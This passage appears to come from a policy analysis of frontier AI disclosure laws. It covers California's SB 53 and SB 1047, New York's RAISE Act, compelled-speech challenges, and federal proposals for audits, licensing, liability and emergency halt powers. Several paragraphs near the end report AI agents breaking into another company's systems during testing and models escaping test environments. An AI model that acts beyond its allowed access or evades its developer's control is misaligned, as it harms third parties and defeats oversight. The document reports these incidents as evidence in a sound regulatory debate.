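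Perault's argument about start-ups is weaker against SB 53 than against other proposals. He was writing about a wide range of bills, including some that would require warning labels or details of training data, and Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025) covered his essay in April, before SB 53 took its final form. He proposes instead a short compulsory fact sheet with each new base model, which could give the release date, supported languages, benchmark scores and training data cutoff date. SB 53's basic transparency report is a similar list without benchmark scores. For frontier developers below the revenue threshold, the larger burdens are incident reporting and the whistleblower rules.

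### Vague terms and binding promises

A developer that cannot tell whether the law covers an event will tend to assume it does, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time while a missed one can bring a fine. In its July letter, CalChamber objected that the draft was unclear. The draft used three overlapping terms (catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability), and one of them covered assisting in a cyberattack, which ordinary software can also do. The draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. CalChamber's coalition wanted the law to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines.

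The September amendments addressed much of this. The legislature made dangerous capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk, limited that definition to single incidents, and excluded information that people could find elsewhere in similar form. Lawyers must still interpret difficult terms, such as "foreseeable and material risk" and a model "evading the control" of its developer. The Chamber of Progress feared investigations "based on assumptions about what a model might enable". That fear seems overstated for incident reports, because loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. It is more justified for risk assessments, which are predictions. For release dates, the least certain term is "substantially modified", but the developer has some control over its meaning because its framework must explain how it applies the term.

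CalChamber's coalition also worried about SB 53's whistleblower protections, which cover reports of danger as well as of illegal acts. The coalition argued that competent people disagree about what is dangerous in experimental research. A cautious company might respond by letting fewer employees see its safety results, which would hurt both research and safety.

In July the coalition argued that a developer should not have to keep using a safeguard just because its published plan mentions it, after a better one becomes available. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, so the law should seldom stop them from switching to a better safeguard. It is more likely to make the frameworks vaguer, because lawyers will prefer "we use appropriate testing" to a named test with a numerical threshold.

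Published documents may also become evidence in lawsuits unrelated to SB 53's penalties. Someone injured with the help of a model could sue the developer for negligence, and would generally have to show that the company could foresee the harm and failed to take reasonable care. A published assessment of the model's dangers would help prove the first point, and a promised safeguard that the company skipped would help prove the second. The Chamber of Progress wrote that detailed publication raises "legal and reputational risks associated with even speculative harms". A company that expects these risks may investigate less or record its findings more vaguely.

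In a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, Bommasani and colleagues suggested instead that companies able to demonstrate good practice might reduce their exposure to liability. Both effects are plausible, because disclosure should help a defendant that kept its promises and hurt one that did not. The liability risk should therefore chill innovation mainly at companies that doubt they can keep the promises they publish.

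CalChamber's coalition also objected to the July draft's requirement for "specific detail" about cybersecurity, comparing it to a bank posting its camera positions and guards' routines online. California removed that phrase. New York still requires detail, so the objection still applies there, although developers have a right to redact.

### Open-weight models and smaller companies

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its developer cannot track what happens to the copies, and CalChamber's coalition said it was infeasible for developers to report incidents in systems that someone else has modified and controls. In September, the coalition asked for a sentence saying that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the legislature passed the bill without one.

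The duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident, but it could learn of a serious attack from the news and would then have to decide within 15 days whether the altered model was still one of "its" frontier models. A company might avoid this problem by keeping its weights private. Start-ups that would have built on the free model would then have to rent access to it on the developer's terms or use a weaker one. This is the clearest way SB 53 could harm companies that have no duties under it.

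The laws could chill innovation in other indirect ways. A large developer that must report incidents may require its business customers, by contract, to monitor misuse and pass the information on, and it may raise prices to cover its own costs. A start-up considering a training run slightly above 10^26 operations may choose a smaller one, because the larger run would bring reporting duties before any revenue. The thresholds may also cover more companies over time. *What counts as an AI startup*, from a16z, calls any fixed compute figure "a time bomb", because computing power keeps getting cheaper and more companies will be able to afford a run that only giants can pay for today. The firm suggests revenue as a better test. SB 53 already uses revenue for its heaviest duties, so cheaper computing alone would bring a small company only the lighter ones.

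Most of the other mechanisms affect only companies above the thresholds. A company that has never started a frontier training run does not have to delay a release to prepare a transparency report, and it has no framework to violate. a16z's Collin McCune warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups" (quoted in Project Liberty, 2025), but that could only happen through these indirect routes or through later changes in the law. The bill's sponsors answered that it "would impose no burden on smaller companies", and *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version, adds that early-stage start-ups cannot afford a training run of that size. Those replies address direct duties but not indirect effects. The opponents' letters describe what might happen without estimating how often, and they could hardly offer cases because they predate the law.

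Opponents also disagree with one another about small companies. CalChamber's coalition complained that SB 53 leaves out small developers whose models may be just as dangerous, while a16z most wants to keep the law from being extended to them.

### Competition with China

In its recommendations for the federal government's AI action plan, a16z warned that rules which stop start-ups competing with larger companies risk "surrendering America's leadership position" to other countries, particularly China. Applied to disclosure laws, the argument is that American developers spend time on reports and sometimes release later, while a Chinese developer selling mainly at home has no such duties and can read everything the Americans publish. If their models are close in capability, a delay of a few weeks may decide which one customers adopt, and customers who build products on one model may be slow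 to switch. The world would then rely more on models from developers outside the reach of American safety law, and the law would have made people less safe as well as less prosperous.

If American companies stopped publishing open-weight models, start-ups could turn to Chinese ones. CalChamber's coalition cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can match the capabilities of large ones. DeepSeek's example also suggests that any American lead is narrow.

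The argument about competition with China depends on the earlier mechanisms, because competition makes a lost week more harmful but does not show that SB 53 causes a developer to lose one. If the law delays a developer by a few days a year, even a lead of two or three months would be much longer than the delay. The statutory definitions also do not mention nationality, so a Chinese developer that offers a large enough model in California may have the same duties, although the attorney general would find it much harder to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

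### Whether a light law leads to a heavier one

The escalation argument is that SB 53, though light itself, makes stricter laws easier to pass. Once a state has defined a frontier developer, set up a reporting channel and assigned an office to run it, a later bill need only lower a threshold or add a duty. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* cites as a precedent an earlier California law that led to long legal battles and, according to the article, left the state trying to recover from a housing shortage. The comparison is loose because SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for penalties, which limits who could start such battles.

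The drafts of SB 53 are better evidence that the requirements could grow. The Assembly committee's July 2025 version included annual audits from 2030 and required developers to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The legislature removed both provisions in September, but a future bill could restore them. Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement ten months later. New York's DIGIT can add reporting requirements by rule, without a new vote. Supporters such as Anthropic openly say they want the option to add requirements.

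But other changes eased the burden on developers. New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, and the 2026 revision cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A July draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the final law leaves any change to the legislature. It also blocks cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. And a disclosure law is not a necessary first step toward stricter rules, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 without one.

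The objection that these laws will escalate has the clearest example behind it, because Illinois took California's design and added to it within a year. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the additions are worthwhile. But a company planning investments for 2030 has to allow for duties that don't exist yet, and that uncertainty can discourage investment even if the duties are never enacted.

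*The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) proposes regulating harmful uses of AI instead of model development. A rule against using AI to commit fraud applies to the person who commits the fraud, so a legislature can make the rule stricter without adding work for the company that trained the model. But such a rule produces no information before the harm occurs, and that information is the main thing supporters of disclosure want. Andreessen Horowitz's *A roadmap for federal AI legislation* includes a national standard for model transparency among its nine pillars, so the firm has not rejected transparency altogether.

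### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A law that makes a company publish something it would otherwise keep to itself is a form of compelled speech. Such a law may still be constitutional, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use to decide whether it is.

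| Test | When courts apply it | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what someone says, and the speech is not commercial | Narrow tailoring to a compelling state interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson* | The speech is commercial | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law may survive |
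| *Zauderer* | The speech is commercial, and the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

Most of the dispute is therefore about which test applies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reviewed a state law requiring social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderate content. A lower court had allowed it under *Zauderer*. The appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies give their views on contested subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement, but suggested that a state could make companies publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

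In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risks their services pose to children and say how they would reduce them. Perault says the ruling also covers disclosures made only to the government. If so, keeping SB 53's summaries of internal risk confidential does not exempt them from the First Amendment.

Perault argues that many proposed AI disclosures have the same defect, because requiring a developer to speculate about future safety risks makes it "express a view". Allon Kedem, an appellate lawyer interviewed in a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, said that a company's message can change even when it is describing its own policies, if it must use categories chosen by the government.

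Disclosures under SB 53 include both facts, such as a model's release date and the number of test tasks it completed, and judgments, such as the statement that its remaining risk is acceptable. The framework requirement resembles the disclosure of existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges seemed willing to accept, since the developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards. But the developer must write a framework even if it has none, and must organise it around the state's definition of catastrophic risk. In September, the legislature dropped one of the more vulnerable provisions, which required developers to explain the reasoning behind their release decisions.

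Defenders can also distinguish the two 2024 cases, which involved companies' judgments about other people's speech and so raised a concern about censorship that a test for biological weapons does not. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones, although experts disagreed about the danger. Later decisions are less helpful to the states. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the risk, as they also dispute how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

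The first major test of an AI disclosure law involves a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It claimed that the law compelled speech. It also claimed that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, as Sokhansanj explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied the *Central Hudson* standard instead of the more lenient *Zauderer*, said it was too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that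 xAI might still win the case.

xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In the Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, the free-speech group argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to an ingredient label and recall that food, drug and car companies all fought disclosure rules that people now take for granted. They also write that courts have consistently rejected arguments like xAI's, which is too strong after *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*.

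*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position at the hearing on 18 November 2026. The judges cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions do not always predict their rulings, but those decisions suggest that the court is more willing to accept compulsory reports than it was in 2024.

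A win for California in the case over training-data summaries would only partly help SB 53. Judge Bernal treated those summaries as commercial speech because customers can use them to choose a product. Supporters defend catastrophic-risk disclosure largely by arguing that the likely victims are not customers. That is a good reason to have the law, but it makes the disclosures harder to defend as commercial speech, and if a court decided they were not, it would probably apply strict scrutiny.

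## The case that disclosure alone protects too little

Many AI safety groups complain that disclosure laws leave developers in charge of their own safety. These groups often welcomed the state laws as a first step, but they object to treating disclosure as enough, especially in a national law that might replace the state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, made this argument in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). ARI called SB 53 a good first step on transparency but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country, because the law lacks outside checks, minimum standards, a way to update the rules and emergency powers. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

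### Companies write the standard they have to meet

SB 53 makes a large developer keep its safety promises but lets it choose which promises to make. In an extreme example from ARI, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant, and then comply by continuing to do nothing. This probably overstates companies' freedom, since a framework must cover ten topics and an empty one would invite a lawsuit.

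A complete framework can still be weak. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 10 percent of a set of weapons-related tasks, and a rival sets its limit at 50 percent. If each releases a model that completes 30 percent, only the first breaks the law, although the two models are equally dangerous. The law therefore exposes the more cautious developer to more legal risk.

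ARI also points out that a company has no duty under SB 53 to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. A company does have this duty if its own framework promises to act, but it can withdraw the promise by publishing a new version with a justification. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) adds that a developer may release a model that fails safety tests it chose itself. Again, only the company's own framework could forbid the release.

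ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A court can judge what is reasonable by what other developers do, so the company with the 50 percent limit would have had to defend that limit. The amended act dropped the reasonableness test. In Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, applauded the New York and California laws but called them "the starting point".

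### Few checks and small fines

Neither California nor New York requires outside checks on whether AI companies keep their promises. The working group whose report shaped SB 53 had recommended such checks, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the group as saying that independent risk assessment is essential "to align commercial incentives with public welfare". According to *SB 53 FAQs*, an earlier version of the bill would have given the attorney general annual reports from outside auditors, the companies' own incident reports and tips from whistleblowers. The legislature removed the audits, so the attorney general now depends mostly on the companies and their employees. ARI expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

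A developer could promise ten tests, run only six, and publish a summary that looks much the same as if it had run them all. SB 53 forbids the company to mislead the public about this, but that does not make the missing tests easier to discover. New York's new office plans to review frameworks, which should help it find weak promises, but it would need more than the framework to tell whether developers kept them.

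The state penalties are small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of that revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. If the company expects a one-in-ten chance that the state will discover a violation and win the case, the expected fine for breaking a promise is at most $100,000, which may be less than the cost of the test it skipped. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations is 0.6 percent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

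Stanford Law School notes that people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act, and that the attorney general has to weigh AI cases against work on consumer protection, antitrust, the environment and civil rights. A developer that breaks several promises could still face several fines, and a public lawsuit might cost it more in lost customers than in fines.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have raised penalties to as much as $1 million a day while keeping the published frameworks and the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, or 6 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Safety groups still objected. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention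 to catastrophic risk but said it did not do enough to keep Americans safe or to justify overriding state laws.

### Reassurance without protection

Critics also worry that a published safety plan will reassure the public and lawmakers without making anyone safer. Stanford Law School argues that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". It cites financial disclosure rules, which did not prevent the 2008 crash, and nutrition labels, which have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure can be insufficient, but not that it achieved nothing, because nobody knows how bad those problems would have been without it.

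A better argument is that disclosure is supposed to work by letting people act on what they learn. An investor who reads a worrying report can sell her shares, and a shopper who reads a label can buy something else. But as supporters of the laws themselves argue, the likely victims of an AI catastrophe need not be customers, so most of them could do little with a risk report. A government could act for them, but SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release, however alarming the report.

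Newsom had used a similar argument against the stricter SB 1047. In his veto message, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full on his blog, thezvi, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 also covers only the largest models and requires less of their developers, so the warning applies to it at least as much. Mowshowitz doubted that this was Newsom's real reason for the veto, since a broader bill would have been even harder for him to sign.

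### Harms that are not catastrophes

Some critics think the laws are aimed at the wrong harms. An employer's AI system that rejects qualified applicants because of their race, or a wave of job losses, can damage thousands of lives without coming close to the definition of catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy supported an early draft of SB 53 partly for its broad whistleblower protections. She complained in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the legislature had "winnowed" them down to certain employees and to catastrophic threats. Eleveld, who co-founded the Transparency Coalition, made a related argument about the earlier bill in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*. The coalition wants developers to disclose their training data because it links careless data practices to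 misinformation and privacy violations.

The same complaint came up in Congress. Steinhauser said that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the June House draft would. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft supported worker training and research into AI's effects on the labour market. These measures would help people adapt to job losses but not prevent them. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to go much further. Her framework would put union and public-interest representatives on AI companies' boards and give the companies a general legal duty to prevent public harm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

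Defenders of the narrow focus can answer that other laws deal with other harms. Newsom's veto message mentioned more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Mowshowitz argues that catastrophe needs its own law because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything once it is available, and only the developer can make it safe before then. Discrimination in hiring depends much more on how an employer uses a model, so a law aimed at developers is a poor way to prevent it. The objection is therefore a weak reason to reject SB 53, but a stronger reason to reject a federal bill that would override state protections against everyday harms and offer only catastrophe rules in return.

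### What stronger laws would add

**Independent audits** would address the problem of companies breaking their promises. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but its auditors will check only whether a company follows its framework and will not have to judge whether the framework is any good. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, was meant to address both compliance and the quality of frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license independent verification organisations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, says developers and verifiers would be held to the same standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Fathom expects competition to improve the verifiers' methods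 and wants the government to revoke the licences of verifiers whose work fails.

Competition could also make auditors lenient. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Licensing reduces that danger but may leave too few auditors. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a pseudonymous commentary, compares this shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. By its account, the FRONTIER Act limits the problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent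 AI spending.

Testing before release would let someone other than the developer find a dangerous capability before the public gets the model. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on White House Executive Order* argues that "just trust the companies" has never been a viable policy and that the government must be able to evaluate national security risks before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing in 2025, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026).

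A more recent House bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). Its co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. To limit delay, the obvious drawback, the bill would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A company would wait longer only if the NSA recommended changes that took time to make.

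Licensing goes further by forbidding a release until the government approves it. The company has to show beforehand that its model is acceptable, whereas a disclosure law leaves the state to find a violation, usually after the model is on the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime for advanced models. Jayapal's framework would license the companies themselves, require new approval every ten years, and charge them fees to fund the system. Licensing once had support within the industry, and OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS. But an overcautious regulator could keep a useful model off the market for months, and large companies can withstand a longer delay than small ones.

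Liability makes a developer pay for harm whether or not anyone foresaw the right safeguard. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, the company would presumably not have to prove that the developer had violated its own framework. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules, compulsory incident reports and a government power to halt dangerous deployments. Developers would probably pass on the cost of insurance and settlements to customers. Liability also does little about the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

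**A power to halt deployment** would let a government act on what it learns. ARI objects that under a disclosure law, officials could learn that a catastrophe is about to happen and be unable to stop it. Several federal proposals include such a power, with penalties for companies that disobey. The FRONTIER Act includes civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the maximum fine for defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act at $20 million a day, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue could owe a year's revenue after 25 days. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe its emergency power as "targeted" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety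 Legislation* (2026). Anthropic's draft is the most restrictive of the four, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | What would justify it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | WLRN |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An incident outside structured testing | Broadband Breakfast |
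| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from specified causes | Baker Botts |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Secretary of Commerce | A serious and immediate danger | Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs |

Critics think several of these conditions are too demanding. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, argues that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control even if the model harmed nobody, but the government could intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

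Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The argument for a narrow power is that officials could abuse a broad one, or respond to a false alarm by shutting down a system that hospitals and businesses rely on. Hashim, who opposes the draft, sees it as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted.

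### Whether it is too early for stricter rules

Those who prefer to begin with disclosure say that nobody yet knows what the stricter rules should be. An accountant can compare a company's books with established accounting standards, but AI auditors have no settled standard for how much testing is enough. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reports that even SB 53's original audit requirement would not have started until 2030, to give auditing standards time to develop. Hochul made a related criticism of the first RAISE Act, writing in a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company told only to avoid unreasonable risk cannot be sure which tests will satisfy a court.

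More specific rules would become outdated quickly. A rule written for chatbots might require a developer to check thousands of answers for dangerous instructions, and the developer could pass without testing whether its model can break into a computer network. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* for using SB 53 to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. But they also say the law should not be the "final chapter", and that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

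The critics answer that technical rules are rigid when they are written into a statute, but that a regulator can revise its rules as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the department could presumably update them without a new vote in Congress. ARI suggests that the standards could start from the best practices in companies' existing commitments. If most large developers run a certain test, a regulator can require the others to run it too. Even before anyone agrees on which tests are best, an auditor can check whether a company ran the ones it promised. This answers the objection fairly well for compliance audits, but less well for licensing or for audits of whether a framework is adequate, because someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

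Critics also say that the incidents of 2026 have made waiting harder to defend. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were treating the breach as a "giant oopsie" that required no new laws. In September, ARI (2026) and 19 other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs said that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compared AI to social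 media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

The breach is good evidence that a disclosure law alone does not keep models contained, since SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. It is weaker evidence for some of the proposed remedies. The model was unreleased, so a review required only before public release might have come too late. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that this leaves a gap for cases like this one. The SAFE AI Act fits the case better because government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well. But most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

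## How state legislatures settled the terms, 2024 to 2026

Earlier versions of the state bills included many of the stronger rules that critics want. Legislative records usually show when a provision was removed, but much less often who wanted it removed.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described developers' duties under the June 2024 version of the bill. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical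 infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the finished model could cause such harm and add reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received incident reports within 72 hours and, from 2027, could have changed the compute threshold. Under the committee's amendments, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model from 2028. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, a duty that none of the three later state laws includes.

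The attorney general could have asked a court for damages, or for an order to shut down or delete a model, if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's summary does not attach that condition to civil penalties, so the state could apparently have fined a developer for careless practices before they caused harm or an imminent threat.

In a letter about the bill, Anthropic asked the legislature to remove or modify "broad pre-harm enforcement" and two other types of provision. It said these lay outside the bill's "safety core" and could be burdensome or antagonise stakeholders. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August 2024 so that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings attributes this change to Anthropic's request and thinks it significantly weakened the bill's protection.

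The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead", according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A smaller Board of Frontier Models became responsible for updating thresholds. The amendments also removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as orders a court could make. The limit on lawsuits is the best-documented concession in the history of these bills, because Anthropic's letter, the amendment and an outside account are consistent. Anthropic, which had asked for the limit, later gave the bill cautious support, so a bill can be weakened by companies that go on to support it.

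The bill divided both the AI industry and the Democratic Party. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth-led group Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed Elon Musk, Anthropic and the newspaper's editorial board among the bill's supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and the congressional Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren among its opponents. Fortune (2024) reported that San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to make such rules instead of the states. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition.

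The California Senate had approved an earlier version of the bill 32–1. The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California lawmakers approve legislation that lays groundwork for AI regulation* (2024). The Senate then approved the final text 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

Newsom had a month to decide whether to sign the bill, and both sides lobbied him heavily, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own while the bill was in the legislature. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of by the risk they posed. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

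Newsom's veto message contained no criticism of the audits or the liability provisions, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". Yet the law he signed a year later kept a compute threshold and dropped the audits and the penalties for harm, so his stated objections do not explain which terms changed. Two outside observers guessed at the motives for the veto. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that people in Sacramento could not predict the bill's effect on the industry, heard many warnings, and may have decided that a veto was safer. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, thought the largest companies had become so powerful that few politicians would oppose them.

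After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a working group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's recommendations still mostly matched the policies he had vetoed, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The exception was legal liability, which the group's report did not seriously discuss and which was also missing from the bill that followed.

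### How SB 53 gained audits and lost them

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). That vote is poor evidence of support for compulsory disclosure, because the bill was then mainly about CalCompute and whistleblowers, and the working group had not yet published its final report. In its analysis for the Senate's final vote, the California Legislature (2025) attributed the whole transparency act to the Assembly's amendments.

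Wiener added the disclosure rules in July. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, strengthened them with his agreement and approved the bill 10–0. The committee noted that the draft still lacked the outside checks the working group had recommended, so it added annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety plans. It also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups.

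Under the July draft, the attorney general would have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027, and could have replaced the compute test with one based on a model's capabilities or a company's finances. But if a company with few resources, or one well behind the frontier, seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only have sent the legislature a proposal for dealing with it.

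The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Twice a year, the committee decides in private which bills that would cost the state money will reach the floor. The San Francisco Public Press counted 260 other bills before the committee that summer. The committee passed SB 53 by 11 votes to 1 on 29 August, in a weaker form. According to Transformer, the audit requirement was removed that week. Cost to the state is an unlikely reason for removing it, since developers would presumably have paid their own auditors.

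On 5 September the Assembly made dozens more changes. By then the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the bill no longer let the attorney general adjust its coverage. The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, contractors had lost whistleblower protection, and companies would send their assessments of internal use to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

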